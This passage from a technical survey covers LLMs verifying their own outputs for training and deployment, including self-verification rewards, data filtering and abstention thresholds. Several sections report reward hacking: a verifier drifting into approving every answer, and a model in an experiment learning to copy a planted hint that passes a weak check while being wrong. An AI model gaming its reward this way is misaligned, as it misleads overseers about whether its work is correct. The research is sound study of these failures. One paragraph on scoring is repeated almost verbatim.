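Partial credit rewards incomplete responses. At the error rates for single constraints, a response that satisfies all six items on a list would score 0.87 on average, and one that fails one item would score 0.77. This small difference is a reason to discount partial scores with $\beta$.

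### Soft-SVeRL: collapse and repair

Without safeguards, training on the model's own verdicts lowered its IFEval score from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse* because the verifier drifts towards approving every item of every response. Most of the damage probably happens before the verifier approves everything, while it still rates some responses higher than others but for increasingly poor reasons.

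They added three safeguards. The simplest is to ask each checklist question several times, which reduces noise.

Another is to keep training the model as a verifier. Some of the training examples are gold examples, responses for which the trainer knows whether each item is satisfied. Others are *replay* examples from the current model, which labels them itself when its votes are clear enough. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are "yes", and as unsatisfied if at most 37.5% are. With three votes, "satisfied" takes a unanimous yes, while a single yes still counts as "unsatisfied". The thresholds are deliberately asymmetric because wrongly approving an item is the error that contributes to the collapse.

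The last safeguard is a penalty on "yes" votes for responses that failed at least one item. The combined objective is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the reward for responses, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ the reward for matching the verifier labels, and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ the rate of "yes" votes on those failed responses. This penalty is blunt. If a response has exactly three bullet points but uses the word "travel", the penalty also discourages the correct "yes" to the question about bullet points. That may be why a smaller penalty worked better. With gold examples and three votes, reducing $\lambda_p$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the final score from 74.8% to 75.6%. Adding replay examples brought it to 76.3%, and eight votes per item instead of three brought it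 to 77.0%.

These scores come from runs of very different lengths:

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Own verdicts, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Own verdicts, all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Original model as a fixed verifier | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 200 | 87.2% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

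The safeguards clearly helped at first, but the stabilised run ended at step 100, well before the unprotected model had lost 19 points. It is therefore unknown whether the safeguards prevent collapse or only delay it. The 3.1-point gain is about 17 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and each improvement in the sequence above is about four, so it is uncertain which safeguards helped more than others.

With the original model as a fixed verifier, the policy hardly improved in 200 steps, but it did not get worse either. The large loss appeared only when the verifier could change along with the policy. Even a well-stabilised version of this model may gain little from its own verdicts, since they carried so little information to begin with.

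All of the stabilised runs used gold examples, so the results don't show whether replay, voting and the penalty would be enough without them. The score also depended on which model wrote the checklists. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, it was 82.4% after 200 steps with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 75.1% with the original Command model's. Much of the knowledge about what to check therefore came from a stronger model.

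### Training the verifier with the answer key

A developer with an answer key can use it to improve a model's poor verdicts. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Trust, But Verify* with a method called RISE. The model solves a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the reference. The score is 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 if the answer isn't in the required box. The trainer then shows the model some of these solutions and asks it to critique each one and predict its score. A correct prediction earns a reward, and both tasks contribute to the same update.

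The checking task needs no further labels because the score for solving the problem serves as the correct answer. The model's verdict doesn't determine the reward for solving the problem, so the model can't raise that reward by judging its own solution leniently.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 8,523 problems from MATH and compared them with models trained only to solve problems. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Its last column gives a baseline, the approximate share of verdicts that would be right if the RISE model called all its answers wrong.

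| Model size | Solving only: right answers | Solving only: right verdicts | RISE: right answers | RISE: right verdicts | RISE: calling every answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 35.8% | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 46.6% | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

In the models trained only to solve problems, the share of verdicts that are right is close to the share of answers that are right. A model that approved nearly every answer would show the same pattern. Ordinary outcome training therefore seems to leave a model whose verdicts are nearly useless for rewarding its own work.

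RISE greatly raised verdict accuracy, but some of the gain may come from learning that most answers are wrong. The smallest model's verdicts were no more accurate than a baseline that calls every answer wrong. On AIME 2024, the model solved 2.9% of the problems and 85.0% of its verdicts were right, while the baseline would have scored up to 97%. The baseline is slightly generous, because the model also had to distinguish wrong answers from unboxed ones. The two larger models beat the baseline by 8 and 12 points, which is better evidence that they can check answers.

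Learning to check answers raised solving accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from using its verdicts after training. When it answered each question four times and weighted the votes by those verdicts, its accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with a plain vote. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2 points from the same weighting.

In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the verifier on solutions from an earlier, finished model instead of the current one. The resulting model solved problems about as well, but its verdicts on its own solutions were much less accurate. A verifier apparently needs training on the current model's mistakes, which the replay examples in Soft-SVeRL are also meant to provide.

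### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the checker

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a reference. Even when it does, faulty reasoning can lead to the right answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to score proofs and used its scores as the reward for the model that writes them.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. A verifier was trained to list the faults in a proof and then give it a score $s'$. If the verifier's output had the required format, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

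This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults it lists. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier on those grades to judge whether the reported faults are real and support the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the result is weaker evidence than new human grades would have been.

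The model that writes proofs (the generator) starts as a copy of the verifier. Yet when Shao and colleagues prompted a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the grade for its written self-analysis. The formula again applies only to output in the right format. If $m$ is 1, the rewards are:

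| Verifier's score | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any given proof, the generator gets the highest reward when its self-score matches the verifier's score. Giving up doesn't increase its reward either. A worthless proof that it correctly scores 0 gets 0.24, while a serious attempt with the same self-score has a higher expected reward if it has any chance of success. But the penalty for a wrong self-score is the absolute difference between the two scores, which is not a proper scoring rule and so encourages exaggerated confidence. The self-score is therefore better suited to deciding whether to keep revising than to expressing a probability.

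As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses, and meta-verification checks confirm or reject any faults reported in them. If the checks confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no faults, it gets 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely, and spot checks agreed well with expert judgement.

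Repeated checking helps when the verifier sometimes detects a flaw. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of detecting it, eight independent analyses have an 83% chance of detecting it at least once. Repetition doesn't help if the verifier always misses the flaw, and the flawed output would then enter the next round of training with a perfect score. The spot checks are the main protection against this.

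Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's judgements. With extensive search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The same final model wrote and checked the proofs. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 of its checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work. This is much stronger evidence for self-verification than results on a puzzle with a simple check, but it depends on a verifier trained on expert grades.

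### Learning to verify from reference solutions

Expert grades of proofs are expensive, but many mathematics datasets already include worked solutions. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use these solutions to teach a model to find its own mistakes. A model that misses an error in a solution can often find it when given a correct solution to compare. They therefore use the same model as a teacher, which sees the reference solution, and as a student, which doesn't, and train the student to write feedback more like the teacher's. They also use the answer key to reward correct verdicts.

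After training, the verifier works without reference solutions. It accepts a solution or returns feedback, and the generator revises its work for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested Qwen3-8B on problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. Its accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained model as verifier. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 17.8% without verification. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had never solved in the initial sorting attempts, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, while the untrained one raised it to 2.1%.

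The verifier also became more selective. Wu and Raghunathan measured coverage as the share of solutions the verifier had accepted by a given round. At the same coverage, the trained verifier's precision was about three to five times that of the untrained one. Its precision also rose with coverage, which is unusual because coverage is normally increased by lowering a threshold, which admits weaker answers. Here, coverage grows because the generator revises rejected solutions. If 40 of the first 100 accepted solutions are right, and revision adds another 100 of which 60 are right, coverage doubles and precision rises from 40% to 50%. With an untrained verifier, scores increased over the rounds but accuracy did not change.

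Training improved the verifier's written feedback as well as its verdicts. In one test, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones, so that only the written feedback differed. Feedback from the untrained model raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

They then trained the generator inside this loop with the verifier frozen. They rewarded the generator when its last revision matched the reference answer, regardless of the verifier's verdict, so a wrong solution earned no reward even if the verifier accepted it. This raised accuracy on first attempts at hard problems, before any feedback, from 36.7% to 47.7%, even though ordinary outcome training had stopped helping.

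A further comparison shows how much the reference solutions contributed:

| Generator training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With feedback from itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the gain came from practice at revising work after feedback, without reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan list the middle row under "not using oracle solutions", but reference answers still determined the reward.

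### The labels each method still uses

The methods differ in whether they use labels to determine the solver's reward, to train the verifier or only to help a developer choose a prompt. Dash and colleagues, for example, list Soft-SVeRL as needing no gold answer, but by "gold answer" they mean a reference answer or outcome, not the labels on checklist items.

| Method | What rewards the solver | Labels in training | Labels or outside help elsewhere |
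|---|---|---|---|
| RLSR | Verdict of a frozen copy | None | Exact checker to develop the judge's prompt and measure errors |
| Countdown test | The model's own verdict | None | Exact scorer to measure accuracy and compare prompts |
| Soft-SVeRL, stabilised | The model's own checklist verdicts | Gold labels on checklist items | Checklists from DeepSeek-R1; exact rules for evaluation |
| RISE | Reference answers | The same answers, reused to train verdicts | Reference answers for evaluation |
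| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Trained verifier's score | Expert grades of proofs and analyses; automatic labels in the last two rounds | Expert spot checks and final grading |
| Self-Trained Verification | Reference answers | Reference solutions and answers to train the verifier | Reference answers to select hard problems |

Only RLSR and the Countdown test avoided outcome labels in every update, and both used tasks where a program could have supplied the reward. DeepSeekMath-V2 is the most promising case for tasks without such a program, because it used expert grades to train a verifier that later labelled new proofs by itself. To repeat this in another field, a developer would first need experts who agree on what a good answer is, and enough of their grades to train both the verifier and the meta-verifier.

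## Training only on outputs the model accepts

The methods in the previous section turn each verdict into a reward. The trainer can also use verdicts to filter the training data, by dropping responses or whole problems whose score falls below a threshold. In GRPO, a dropped response has no effect on the update, while a response with a reward of 0 becomes less probable whenever others in its group earn 1. The trainer can use one criterion to drop problems and another, such as a majority vote, to reward the remaining responses.

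In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the model samples responses and learns to imitate only those that pass a filter. STaR used an answer key as the filter.

### The same threshold on hard problems

The verifier in the earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose a developer makes it stricter, so that it accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The table compares the two versions on 1,000 answers to the original problems, where the model is right 60% of the time, and on 1,000 answers to hard problems, where the model is right 10% of the time.

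| Problems | Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First | 540 | 120 | 660 | 18% |
| Original | Strict | 360 | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Hard | First | 90 | 270 | 360 | 75% |
| Hard | Strict | 60 | 45 | 105 | 43% |

A fixed threshold that gives clean data on the original problems gives data that is nearly half wrong on the hard ones, where training could help most. Acceptance by the strict verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 12, but on the hard problems those odds are only 1 to 9 before verification. For only 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, acceptance would have to multiply the odds by 171. A verifier that accepts 60% of right answers could then accept only about 0.35% of wrong ones.

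A stricter verifier also shifts the accepted answers away from hard problems. Hard problems supply half of the 2,000 answers, but 35% of the answers the first verifier accepts and only 22% of the answers the strict one accepts. The shift is probably larger in practice, because the example assumes that right answers score equally well on both kinds of problem, and models tend to be less confident on hard ones.

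*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) reports figures for filtering by agreement, based on eight attempts by Qwen3-4B at each of 29,434 problems. On 9,218 of the problems, no more than six attempts agreed. In 28% of this uncertain group, the most common answer had less than half the votes, which the paper treats as no usable vote. In the rest of the group, the most common answer was right only 69% of the time. Across all the problems, 9% had no usable vote, and the most common answer was right on 87% of the others. These figures imply that when at least seven attempts agreed, their answer was right about 93% of the time. Keeping only those problems would therefore give fairly clean labels, but it would discard nearly a third of the set, including most of the problems the model could still learn from.

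A high agreement threshold also becomes less safe during training. Wang and colleagues, whose work on unreliable majority votes was discussed earlier, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2025 problems. Almost none of its pseudo-labels were right, yet the majority's share of the responses rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Requiring strong agreement would have let in more wrong labels as training went on.

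This tilt towards easy samples limits what models learn to solve. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared self-training with training on an outside teacher's solutions, using matched amounts of data. Of the problems that the original model rarely or never solved, the model learned to solve zero to two per run with each self-training method, and eight to eleven with the teacher's solutions. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns of the same tilt in models that handle images, and mixes the selected samples with others to preserve variety.

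One way around this is to get labels from easier questions. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* has the model work on problems that isolate parts of a hard one, where its attempts agree more often. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) builds labels for larger problems from answers to smaller ones, instead of having the model answer the larger problems directly. On one task, finding the longest run of repeated items, the accuracy of direct labels fell from 87.1% to 54.9% over successive rounds of training, while that of composed and filtered labels stayed above 96%. This approach works only when a problem splits into parts that the model can solve.

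### Dropping whole problems

Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, tested how strict a problem filter should be. Their method, ConSelf, has test inputs for each programming problem but not the correct outputs. The model writes 15 programs per problem. ConSelf runs them all, clusters programs with identical outputs, and computes the semantic entropy across the clusters. It drops problems with high entropy, where the outputs vary widely between programs, and those with zero entropy, where all the programs produce the same outputs and there is nothing to compare.

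On the remaining problems, the model learns to prefer the program whose outputs agree most with the others, and the method gives more weight to pairs in which that agreement is strong. These are the average scores for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B over four coding benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6% |
| All problems, equal weights | 60.1% |
| All problems, weighted by agreement | 61.0% |
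| Filtered problems, weighted by agreement | 63.3% |

Training on 46,734 unfiltered examples made the model slightly worse, but training on 6,372 filtered examples improved it.

The researchers then varied the filter's threshold, which runs from 0 to 1. As the filter became stricter, the share of pairs with a correct preferred program and a wrong rejected one rose from about 15% to over 60%. The trained model improved most at a threshold of 0.3. It improved less at stricter thresholds because the remaining data covered too few problems.

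ConSelf uses no correct outputs in its updates, but it needs them to find the best threshold, which Zhang and colleagues chose for each model on a separate set of problems. The best value was 0.3 for two models and 0.55 for the third, so a developer can't safely copy the threshold from one model to another.

### What a wrong accepted answer costs

Changing ConSelf's threshold changes both the number of examples and their quality. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the number fixed and varied the quality. In every run, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,300 accepted programs it had written for the same introductory programming problems, and they used hidden tests to control how many of those programs were correct. The last column gives the gain we would see if it were exactly proportional to the share of correct programs.

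| Right programs in the training set | Gain on new problems (points) | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of training programs that are correct. A wrong program contributed almost nothing, but did little other harm beyond taking up a place in the training set. If the same held for the hard problems in the worked example, an answer accepted by the strict verifier would be worth 57% as much as a correct answer on average, and one accepted by the first verifier 25%. On the original problems, strictness would matter much less, with 95% for the strict verifier and 82% for the first.

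Rejecting right programs did little harm in training. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the right programs for every problem and filled their places from the remaining quarter, the result changed by −0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a quarter of the programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points. In deployment, by contrast, every right answer that a system withholds is a loss to some user.

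In the experiment, each problem kept the same number of places in the training set, so no problem dropped out. A confidence threshold doesn't guarantee this. If only one of ten attempts at a hard problem is right, rejecting that answer removes the problem from the training set. The experiment therefore shows that a trainer can discard most of the right answers to a problem, but not the whole problem.

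A strict filter also needs more samples. In the worked example, it would need about 3.4 times as many answers to the hard problems as the first verifier to accept the same number. Zhou and colleagues tested whether extra sampling can replace a strict filter. They drew either 8 or 32 programs per problem and trained on the same number of accepted programs in each case. Drawing 32 instead of 8 added 1.62 points when the filter required every test to pass. The gain was 0.31 points, which could be chance, when the filter kept programs that passed at least half the tests but not all. The strict filter with 8 samples beat the lenient one with 32 by 1.78 points.

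A second set of experiments used complete video-game projects. The strict filter accepted a project only if a game engine launched it without errors, and 73 of 888 projects from the starting model passed. The lenient filter accepted 887. One round of training with the strict filter raised the share of clean launches on unfamiliar types of game from 8.8% to 13.6%, and three rounds raised it to 42.2%. After one round with the lenient filter and the same number of projects, the share was 8.6%.

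All these filters were programs, and the tests in the first experiments are outcome labels. The results show how much a filter's precision matters, but they don't show whether a model's own verdicts can be that precise.

Zhou and colleagues also used the same kinds of error in a GRPO reward, where rejecting right answers was no longer harmless. With a correct verifier, 48.8% of groups had equal rewards and gave no training signal. When the verifier rejected a quarter of right programs, only 14.1% of groups had equal rewards, because many groups of entirely right programs now contained an apparent failure. Training then pushed the model away from programs that worked. By the end of training, 60.8% of its programs were right, against 69.6% with a correct verifier. The difference on new problems was too uncertain to rank the two kinds of error, but a strict verifier that works well as a filter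 can clearly work poorly as a reward.

### A strict filter needs a large pool

In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) used 200 labelled questions to train a model to judge its own solutions, then used it to filter solutions to unlabelled questions. They compared keeping every solution the model accepted with keeping only the tenth or so it accepted with the highest confidence. The mathematics experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the other experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short programs to answer questions about images.

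| Task and unlabelled questions | No training | All accepted solutions | Most certain solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 10,000 | 25.2% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| Mathematics, 100,000 | 25.2% | 27.4% | 30.1% |
| Images, about 9,000 | 52.2% | 53.4% | 52.2% |
| Images, about 91,000 | 52.2% | 53.6% | 54.1% |

The strict filter left only 338 solutions from the small image pool, and the model did no better than before training. It left 3,551 from the large pool, and there the strict filter helped. The differences are small, and the mathematics test had only 500 questions, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

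The best mathematics result was close to the 30.6% from training on 3,000 labelled examples. But the method used more than 200 labels, because Kato and colleagues also used 500 labelled mathematics questions for validation, to decide when to stop training and how strict the filter should be.

### Checking only where the vote is weak

Instead of one threshold for every problem, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, let the model's agreement with itself determine how the trainer uses its verdicts. The model answers each problem 64 times. What happens next depends on the majority's share of the votes:

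- At 60% or more, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. The model also practises checking answers, with this label as the standard, and right-looking responses of unusual length earn a small bonus to keep the solutions varied.
- From 40% to 60%, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label without any check.
- Below 40%, the model checks up to five of the most common answers eight times each, by substituting the answer back into the problem. Among the answers that pass more than half of their checks, the one with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label. If none passes, the trainer skips the update.

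The zones exist because checking helped most where agreement was low. There, the labels the verifier chose were up to about 5 points more accurate than majority votes. In the middle zone, the two were about equally accurate.

The more often the verifier approves wrong answers, the less often the trainer skips problems whose candidates are all wrong. Suppose all five candidates are wrong and the verifier approves a wrong answer 30% of the time, independently on each check. Each candidate then has a 6% chance of passing most of its eight checks, and the chance that at least one of the five passes is 26%, so the trainer skips about three in four such problems. If the verifier approves wrong answers 60% of the time, the chance that at least one passes rises to 99%, and the trainer skips only about 1% of them.

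On six benchmarks, the method raised the average single-response accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base to 42.5%, compared with 32.7% for ordinary majority-vote training and 45.6% for training on correct answers. The verifier alone accounted for little of the gain. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method and reported results on five of the benchmarks. Average accuracy was 35.8% without the verifier or the length bonus, 37.0% with only the verifier and 42.3% with both. Adding only the verifier slightly lowered the score on two benchmarks. No comparison isolates the effect of the skipped updates.

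The filter also still accepted many wrong answers. Li and colleagues penalised the verifier more heavily for approving wrong answers than for rejecting right ones, but its false-positive ratio was still about 0.6. Late in training, about 30% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, though labels from ordinary majority voting were about 20 points less accurate.

### Buying labels for the problems that matter most

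*When Self-Belief Misleads* used the answer key to give zero weight to problems whose majority vote was wrong. Training on the remaining problems stayed stable, while ordinary majority-vote training collapsed, so wrong votes were the main cause of collapse in these runs. This filtering isn't a usable training method because it requires already having the correct answers.

The paper's practical method, CARE, buys true labels for a fifth of the problems in each batch. To decide which labels are worth buying, it uses the distance between the advantages that the true label would give, $A$, and those the vote gives, $\tilde A$:

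$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

In the earlier group of eight responses, five give the same wrong answer, two give a second answer and one gives a third. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, $s$ is 5.3 if the second answer is right, close to the maximum of 5.7. If all eight responses are wrong, $s$ is only 2.8, because the true label would make every advantage zero. A label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes gives the right answer but more often gives a particular wrong one, and less useful when it never gives the right answer.

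Since $s$ depends on the true label, CARE trains two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's internal states, the spread of the answers and the response lengths. The classifiers learn from the labels CARE has already bought. For the two larger models in the table, CARE keeps the vote on the quarter of problems where it looks most reliable. It buys labels for the 20% where they seem most valuable and drops the remaining 55%. For the smallest model it keeps only a tenth of the votes. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

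| Training labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for the 20% with the highest real $s$, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding true labels for randomly chosen problems didn't help as long as the votes on the other problems were kept. CARE beat a method that was given the real value of every label, probably because that method kept all the remaining votes and CARE dropped most of them. Several of these methods also did better when they trained only on the problems with true labels, without any votes. Much of CARE's advantage thus seems to come from dropping votes. It still uses many true labels, covering about 3,500 of the 17,398 training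 problems in each pass.

### Errors that pass every filter

Filtering by a verdict can't remove the wrong answers that the verdict accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied how such errors grow when the verdict is also the reward. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every right answer, as the paper assumes, accuracy is $p(1-q)$. It falls while acceptance rises whenever

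$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} > 0$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, raising acceptance by 0.06 does not improve accuracy if the wrong share rises by about 0.05 or more. Accepted errors can also reinforce themselves, because the more common they are among accepted responses, the more they contribute to the next update.

In the paper's language-model experiment, a small Qwen model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong, so copying it passed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. Moya and colleagues built the task to make cheating easy, so the result shows that this failure is possible but doesn't show that it is typical.

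They also proved that the training record, which contains the prompts, responses, verdicts and anything calculated from them, isn't enough to detect these errors, because it would look the same if every accepted response were right. A stricter threshold on the same verdict or a longer log therefore can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of right answers. Such a guarantee requires outside information about correctness. When an audit checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and the trainer used the results to steer the model away from the errors, accuracy reached 95.2%. Auditing every accepted response raised it only to 97.2%.

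Human labels can also limit a filter's error rate. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) automatically labels some runs by AI agents as failures and trains on those labels. It uses human-labelled tasks to set the threshold for automatic labelling, so that with high probability no more than 10% of the automatic labels are wrong. In six tests, between 0% and 4.1% were wrong. The method keeps the human-labelled tasks out of training and uses them to recheck the limit after each retraining.

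### When to keep the noisy problems

Wilson and colleagues found that unrelated errors cancel across a large batch. If so, a trainer might do better to keep every problem than to drop those with wrong labels. The experiments above gave mixed results. ConSelf did better with filtered data than with all of it, but did worse when the filter was too strict. In the image experiments, stricter filtering worked better only when the pool was large.

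Part of the disagreement comes from batch size and the length of training. The runs in *When Self-Belief Misleads* used 32 problems per update and went through the data twice, while the short run by Wilson and colleagues used 256. In the earlier calculation with unrelated errors, cutting the batch from 256 to 32 would raise the misdirection from 0.26 to 0.50. Errors that cancel at first can also become related later in training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to the way an update on one problem changes the model's answers to others, and tests this in simulations and a small transformer. Keeping more examples, even if they are noisier, is therefore more likely to work in a short run with large batches, or when a strict filter would leave only a few hundred examples. For long runs and repeated data, a strict filter is safer, provided that the pool is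 large enough to replace the examples it removes.

Filtering by confidence tends to remove scattered errors first, because they tend to produce low agreement. These are also the errors most likely to cancel, so the drop in error rate can overstate the benefit of filtering. The remaining errors are those the model makes consistently, and some may come from one habit that affects many problems. Suppose a filter halves the error rate from 40% to 20%, and the trainer refills the batch to 256 problems. If the gradients from the remaining errors are as aligned with one another as the correct gradients are, the same formula gives a misdirection of 0.26, as it did before filtering.

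## Answering only when the model accepts its own answer

A model's judgements can filter a deployed system's answers as well as training data. The system gives the answers that the model accepts and withholds the rest. Researchers call this *selective prediction* and studied it long before language models existed.

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. If a mistake and a refusal each carry a fixed penalty, the best policy is to answer only when the probability of being right is above a threshold set by those penalties. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studied the trade-off between how often a classifier answers and how often it is wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied selective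 classification to trained networks by putting a threshold on their confidence. Much of the work on language models also puts a threshold on a trained model's confidence.

The main decision is then where to set the threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes how a stricter threshold can lower the selective risk (the error rate among the answers given) but also lowers coverage.

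### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $p - 3(1-p)$. This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75, so a system with calibrated confidence should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. For any other break-even point $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%.

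Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating such a penalty in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing.

The table shows the earlier example, in which the model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, under three penalties. The model accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones at the first threshold, and 60% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones at the strict threshold.

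| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 400 | 200 | −600 | −3,000 |
| First threshold | 540 | 120 | 420 | 180 | −540 |
| Strict threshold | 360 | 20 | 340 | 300 | 180 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the strict threshold scores best, even though 82% of the answers at the first threshold are right and the break-even point is only 75%. Loosening the threshold from strict to first adds 280 answers, of which 180 (64%) are right, so the score falls by 120 points. The 75% rule applies to each answer, so a set of answers that averages above 75% can still include a group that lowers the score.

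On the hard problems from the previous section, where the model is right 10% of the time, the system loses 75 points with the strict threshold and 720 with the first one, so it should not answer them at all.

### Telling the model the threshold

The simplest way to apply the rule is to put it in the prompt and let the model decide. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with 1,000 short factual questions on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than if they had never answered. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, their scores work out at between −230 and −1,080 points per 1,000 questions.

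The stated threshold had almost no effect on how often models abstained. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that line in place changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Models answered some questions at a high threshold but abstained on them at a lower one, which is inconsistent with having a fixed belief about the answer. For one model, this kind of inconsistency affected about 40% of the questions.

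The models misjudged their answers, but they also failed to apply the threshold. Even when Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Moon also cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored worse at 75% and 90% than if they had always abstained.

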